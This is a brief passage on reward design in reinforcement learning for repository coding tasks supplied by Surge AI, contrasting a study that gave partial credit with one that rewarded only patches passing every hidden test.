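Researchers have used both kinds of reward even on repository tasks from the same supplier, the data company Surge AI. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* gave partial credit in October 2026. A month later, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* rewarded a patch only if it passed every hidden test.
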